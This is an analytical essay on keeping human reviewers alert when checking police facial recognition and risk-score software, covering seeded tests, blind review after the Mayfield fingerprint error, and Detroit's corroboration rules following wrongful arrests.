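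### Seeded tests for face searches

The most useful test in a retrospective search is a candidate list that omits the right person. The force films a volunteer on an ordinary street camera, makes sure that the volunteer's photograph isn't in the database, and submits the footage as a normal request. The software returns lookalikes, and the only correct answer is that none of them matches. A test coordinator must intercept the operator's answer before it reaches an investigator, because the lookalikes are real people and picking one names an innocent person as a suspect.

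Other test cases must include the right person, or an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everyone. Gan and Gan calculate that testing an operator on 100 cases with an error and 100 without would measure sensitivity (*d*′) with a standard error of about 0.25 under their assumptions. Two such tests a year apart would reliably detect a single operator's decline only if sensitivity fell by at least about 0.7, such as from 1.96 to 1.26.

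The lists also have to stay equally difficult from year to year. A force could store some of them and give them to different operators later to see whether the operators had changed. It could also use fresh lists from the current software to see whether the job had changed, for example because a better algorithm now finds closer lookalikes.

To find out why operators are missing errors, the force can give them some cases with the software's ranking and others without it. If they have become worse at both, they have probably lost skill or concentration. If they have become worse only when they see the ranking, they are probably deferring to it. Gan and Gan offer a more exact version, which assumes that the person and the software make independent errors and that the software shows a score:

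*d*′(together)² = *d*′(person)² + *d*′(software)²

If their errors are independent, an operator with a *d*′ of 1.5 and software with a *d*′ of 2 should reach 2.5 together. If they reach only 2, the operator is adding nothing. In face matching, people and software find some of the same pairs hard, so their errors are probably not independent, and part of the shortfall would come from shared errors rather than from the operator deferring to the software.

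Domestic violence risk scores need a different kind of seeded case, because nobody can know in advance which woman will be attacked. A trainer can write a case file and enter one answer wrongly, so that the software returns a risk level that the file plainly contradicts, and then check whether the officer notices.

Test cases stop working if reviewers recognise them as tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that the test images inserted into airport screening sometimes look artificial or show unlikely situations, which could make them less effective. An operator might also spot a test request if it came from a detective nobody has heard of. In evidence to Parliament, White and colleagues asked for similar testing, in which each organisation would use its own images and procedures to measure the errors of its staff as well as its software. Their proposal goes further than paperwork audits,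 which most British forces have not yet shown they complete.

### Testing a live system without stopping anyone

When an operator accepts a live facial recognition alert, officers move towards a person, so a careless test of operators could do harm. The safest test shows the operator a recorded face beside a lookalike's photograph, laid out like any other alert, and the system stops the operator's answer from reaching officers. Forces could run enough of these tests to measure reliably how well operators compare faces on screen.

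Testing officers on the street requires volunteers. The testers pair a volunteer's face with an invented watchlist entry for someone else, and he walks past the camera. The officers, who must not know he is a volunteer, then have to work out from his answers and documents that he isn't the person listed. An officer who thinks a man is wanted for violence may handcuff him or draw a weapon, so the invented entry should be for something minor, and a supervisor who knows about the test should stand close enough to end it.

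Officers who lose sight of the volunteer could also stop a passer-by who looks like him. The supervisor therefore has to call off the test as soon as officers lose him, and everyone who saw the alert has to see the cancellation, which did not happen in Baltimore County. Because of these risks, a force would do better to run only a few street tests, to see whether officers accept good proof of identity, and to count errors with on-screen tests.

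### Putting more errors in front of the reviewer

Most of the suggested remedies for a decline in oversight come from airports, flight simulators and face-matching experiments, mostly with volunteers. Blind fingerprint review and corroboration rules are the main ones with a record in police work.

Seeded tests might themselves be a remedy, because they make errors more common. If London added 100 false alerts a year to its operators' screens, about one alert in 20 would be false, compared with one in 208 now, so an operator trying to make as few mistakes as possible would need much less evidence to reject a match.

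The tests would take operators' time and lead them to reject some correct alerts they would otherwise have accepted. Buser and colleagues' results show that inserted images can measure detection, but not how much they improve it. Feedback might even undo the benefit. Airport screeners see a message when they miss an inserted image, but in Weatherford and colleagues' experiments, feedback made people miss a larger share of the rare mismatches. A force could give some operators immediate feedback on the tests and others a monthly summary, then see which group catches more.

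Training can also include errors. The Berlin life-support experiments suggest that operators should practise on false matches, the error they are meant to catch, and not just be told about faces the software missed.

A demonstration in which the software gets everything right may do harm. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people saw only correct predictions for one round and got feedback on their answers. Afterwards, they relied on the software more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. A supplier's sales demonstration, or a training day with carefully chosen examples, could easily have the same effect on police.

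The accuracy figure a trainer quotes also affects how much the software's mistakes mislead people. Kokje and colleagues gave 94 students predictions from software that was right about 93% of the time. They described the software as 95% accurate for one block of pairs and 70% accurate for another, and gave no figure for a third. Wrong predictions reduced the students' accuracy most when they believed the 95% figure. With the 70% figure, students did slightly worse on the pairs the software had judged correctly. Leaving the figure out seems to be the better choice.

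### Going back to manual work

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether briefly doing a task by hand makes people better at monitoring its automation. Participants supervised automated engine gauges in a flight simulator. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group controlled the gauges manually for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring badly did so. A third group left the automation on throughout.

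Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that all three groups caught few automation failures during their first 40 minutes of monitoring the automated system. Monitoring improved after a period of manual work, whether everyone did it or only the poor monitors. The manual work took just ten minutes, and a force could reduce the total time by assigning it only to poor monitors, although it would first have to identify them. The experiment can't show how often people would need manual work over several years.

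It is also unclear what manual work would mean for a face search. Nobody can look through millions of photographs, but an operator could compare footage with twenty photographs shown in random order and without scores. Detectives could investigate an occasional minor case without running a search, though the delay might let a suspect get away. An officer assessing domestic violence could set a risk level before the software calculated one.

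Forces may be tempted to drop this practice just as their tools improve. In Gan and Gan's mathematical model, an organisation with a very good automated checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with a weaker checker. But the organisation with the better checker stops paying for practice to keep its total costs down, so it catches only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, while the other still catches 75%. These figures are based on invented values.

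Some industries have a legal minimum for practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in their role every quarter, and those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. They also take an annual operating test. Gan and Gan suggest applying all three requirements to people who check automated work, but basing the minimum on how many errors the organisation needs its reviewers to catch. Without the test, a police force could meet the minimum with easy cases and not learn whether its reviewers can still catch errors.

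### Judging before the software does

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the software's can notice a disagreement that would otherwise never arise. This is easy to arrange with a risk score, and recording each officer's first answer also lets the force see when the score changed the officer's mind.

Face searches make an independent first judgment harder, because the software chooses whom the operator sees. The operator can still write down what is visible in the footage before opening the list. In Alvi Choudhury's case, an operator who had written "no beard, big nose, about 35" might have found it harder to accept his photograph. Hiding the scores and shuffling the faces would also keep the software's ranking from influencing the operator's first answer. The operator could see the ranking afterwards, since it is useful information: the highest-ranked face is more likely to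 be right.

Recording an answer before seeing the software's takes a minute or two per search, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment answered first but still gave up some correct answers when the software was wrong. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, the software's answers came to influence even people's first answers. Answering first may help with the next face but do little about an existing habit of following the software.

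### Choosing and combining reviewers

White and colleagues expect forces to gain much more from choosing people who are already good at comparing faces than from training. Confidence is a poor basis for choosing, because most people underestimate how hard the task is and misjudge their own ability. A force should instead select operators with a short, validated test, which it can repeat later to monitor them.

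A small force may have few applicants to choose from. Selecting operators for their skill at recognizing faces also doesn't help when a skilled operator is hurrying or has decided that the software is always right.

Combining several people's answers can help even if none of them is exceptional. Suppose three operators each catch 70% of false matches and reject 10% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the majority decides, they catch 78% of false matches and reject under 3% of true ones, so both kinds of error become less common. If any one of them can veto a match, they catch 97% of false matches but reject 27% of true ones. White and colleagues say that the most accurate results come from combining several people's judgements with the output of algorithms.

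Using three operators costs three times as much as using one, so a force might use three only for matches that could lead to an arrest. The gain shrinks if the operators discuss the case first, or if a poor photograph misleads all three in the same way.

### The Mayfield fingerprint and blind review

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A database search returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner decided that the print was Mayfield's, and a second examiner and the head of the unit confirmed it.

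In April the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. The FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed fingerprint expert agreed with the FBI. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's inspector general, examined the mistake. The two men's prints were unusually similar, which is likely when a search covers millions of prints. After finding some real similarities, the examiners began to see details in the blurred print that were present only in Mayfield's clear one. The second examiner also knew that a respected colleague had already made the identification, so the confirmation was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

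The FBI's laboratory now requires examiners to record what they see in the crime-scene print before they look at a candidate's. In some cases, including those that depend on a single print, a second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing what the first one decided.

An experiment supports having a second examiner check each comparison independently. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Five examiners made a total of six errors in which they matched prints from different people. No two examiners made the same error, so an independent second examination would have caught all six. It would also have caught most of the cases where examiners failed to match prints from the same person, which were much more common. However, the examiners knew they were taking part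 in a study, and fingerprints may be easier to match than faces in a dark video.

If second examiners receive only the matches that a colleague accepted, they know what the colleague thought, even if the form doesn't show it. To hide the first answer, the force has to mix in some rejected candidates, which adds to the work of doing the comparison twice. The EU requires two people to verify a match separately, but this check will work only if forces arrange the queue in this way. Blind review also can't prevent a false match when an innocent person looks enough like the offender to fool most examiners.

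### Time for each search

The other remedies all take time, so operators may rush them unless the force also reduces each operator's caseload. Airport data give some idea of what a heavy workload does. *Newsletter 19* (2018) from CASRA, a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study that used inserted images to measure screeners' detection. When the workload was high, detection dropped by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on.

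A limit on searches per shift would be expensive but feasible. British forces run about 300,000 searches of the national database a year. Spending ten extra minutes on each would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time staff. No police force seems to have tested whether the extra time would improve detection. Operators might spend it looking longer at the same misleading photograph, and managers might get round a limit by letting investigators review the candidates themselves.

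### Detroit's rule on corroboration

A corroboration rule requires police to have independent evidence before they arrest someone on a match that a reviewer has accepted, so it depends less on the reviewer's attention. Suppose reviewers see 100 false matches and catch 80. Without the rule, police might arrest the other 20 people. With the rule, if independent evidence wrongly points to an innocent person 5% of the time, they would arrest one. If reviewers catch only 60, wrongful arrests rise from one to two with the rule and from 20 to 40 without it.

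Detroit learned that the wording of such a rule matters. Its 2019 policy already said that a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. But in February 2023 its police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking, and held her for 11 hours. The police blamed the photo line-up that followed the match, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. Because a witness had also picked her out, officers could believe they had followed the policy. The ACLU of Maryland says that in most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received a warning of this kind and arrested an innocent person anyway.

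Another wrongful arrest led to a stricter rule. Police had arrested Robert Williams for a theft from a shop after a false match, and an employee who hadn't been there during the theft picked his photograph from six. Williams sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the settlement. Its main terms are:

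- Police can't arrest someone, or request a warrant, on the basis of a match and a line-up identification alone. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that there is independent evidence against the suspect.
- The witness must have seen the offender in person. An officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect presents them one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness that police used facial recognition.
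- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each match, and two commanding officers must approve an arrest in writing.
- Any warrant request must include a report on the match, and prosecutors receive the details of anything in the original image, such as poor light, that makes the match less reliable.
- Officers who break the rules face dismissal.

The department also agreed to audit arrests since 2017 that followed matches and to tell prosecutors about any made without independent evidence. It can't weaken the new protections for four years, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

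The rule that a line-up can't contain a photograph from the search gives less protection than it appears to. A different photograph of the same lookalike will still resemble the offender more than the fillers do. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can show the pictures one at a time, which prevents hints but doesn't make the lookalike resemble the offender any less. So much depends on the evidence that police must have before the line-up. If a supervisor accepts weak evidence, such as the suspect living nearby, the witness's choice can make a poor case look strong.

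The form that commanders sign lists DNA matches, fingerprint matches, phone records and witness statements as possible evidence, and has several spaces marked "other". A tired commander could tick a box as easily as a tired operator could accept a face match. The opinion piece in Eurasia Review suggests a good test for commanders, which is to ask what would still connect the person to the crime if the software's suggestion were removed from the file.

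Detroit has almost stopped using facial recognition since the settlement. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) lists 102 searches in 2023 and 27 in 2024. BridgeDetroit reported nine in 2025, only one of which produced a lead. The department attributes the drop to the new rules. The settlement may not explain all of it, because the rules took effect only in August 2024 and the police had already begun changing their procedures after Woodruff sued in 2023.

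We have less evidence about whether officers obey the rules after they get a match. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no searches that violated policy from January to mid-September 2025. That is the department's own count, and it covers searches, whereas the most important rules concern what happens afterwards. The department told BridgeDetroit it had no figures on how many searches had led to an arrest. It said it had finished the audit of old cases, but it couldn't immediately provide a summary of the findings.

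With one lead in a year, Detroit's officers had hardly any opportunity to break the rule on arrests. Nine searches also give the city's examiners very little practice, so the city can't assume they would recognise a false match. If its police start using the software more often again, they will need seeded tests to check whether examiners can.
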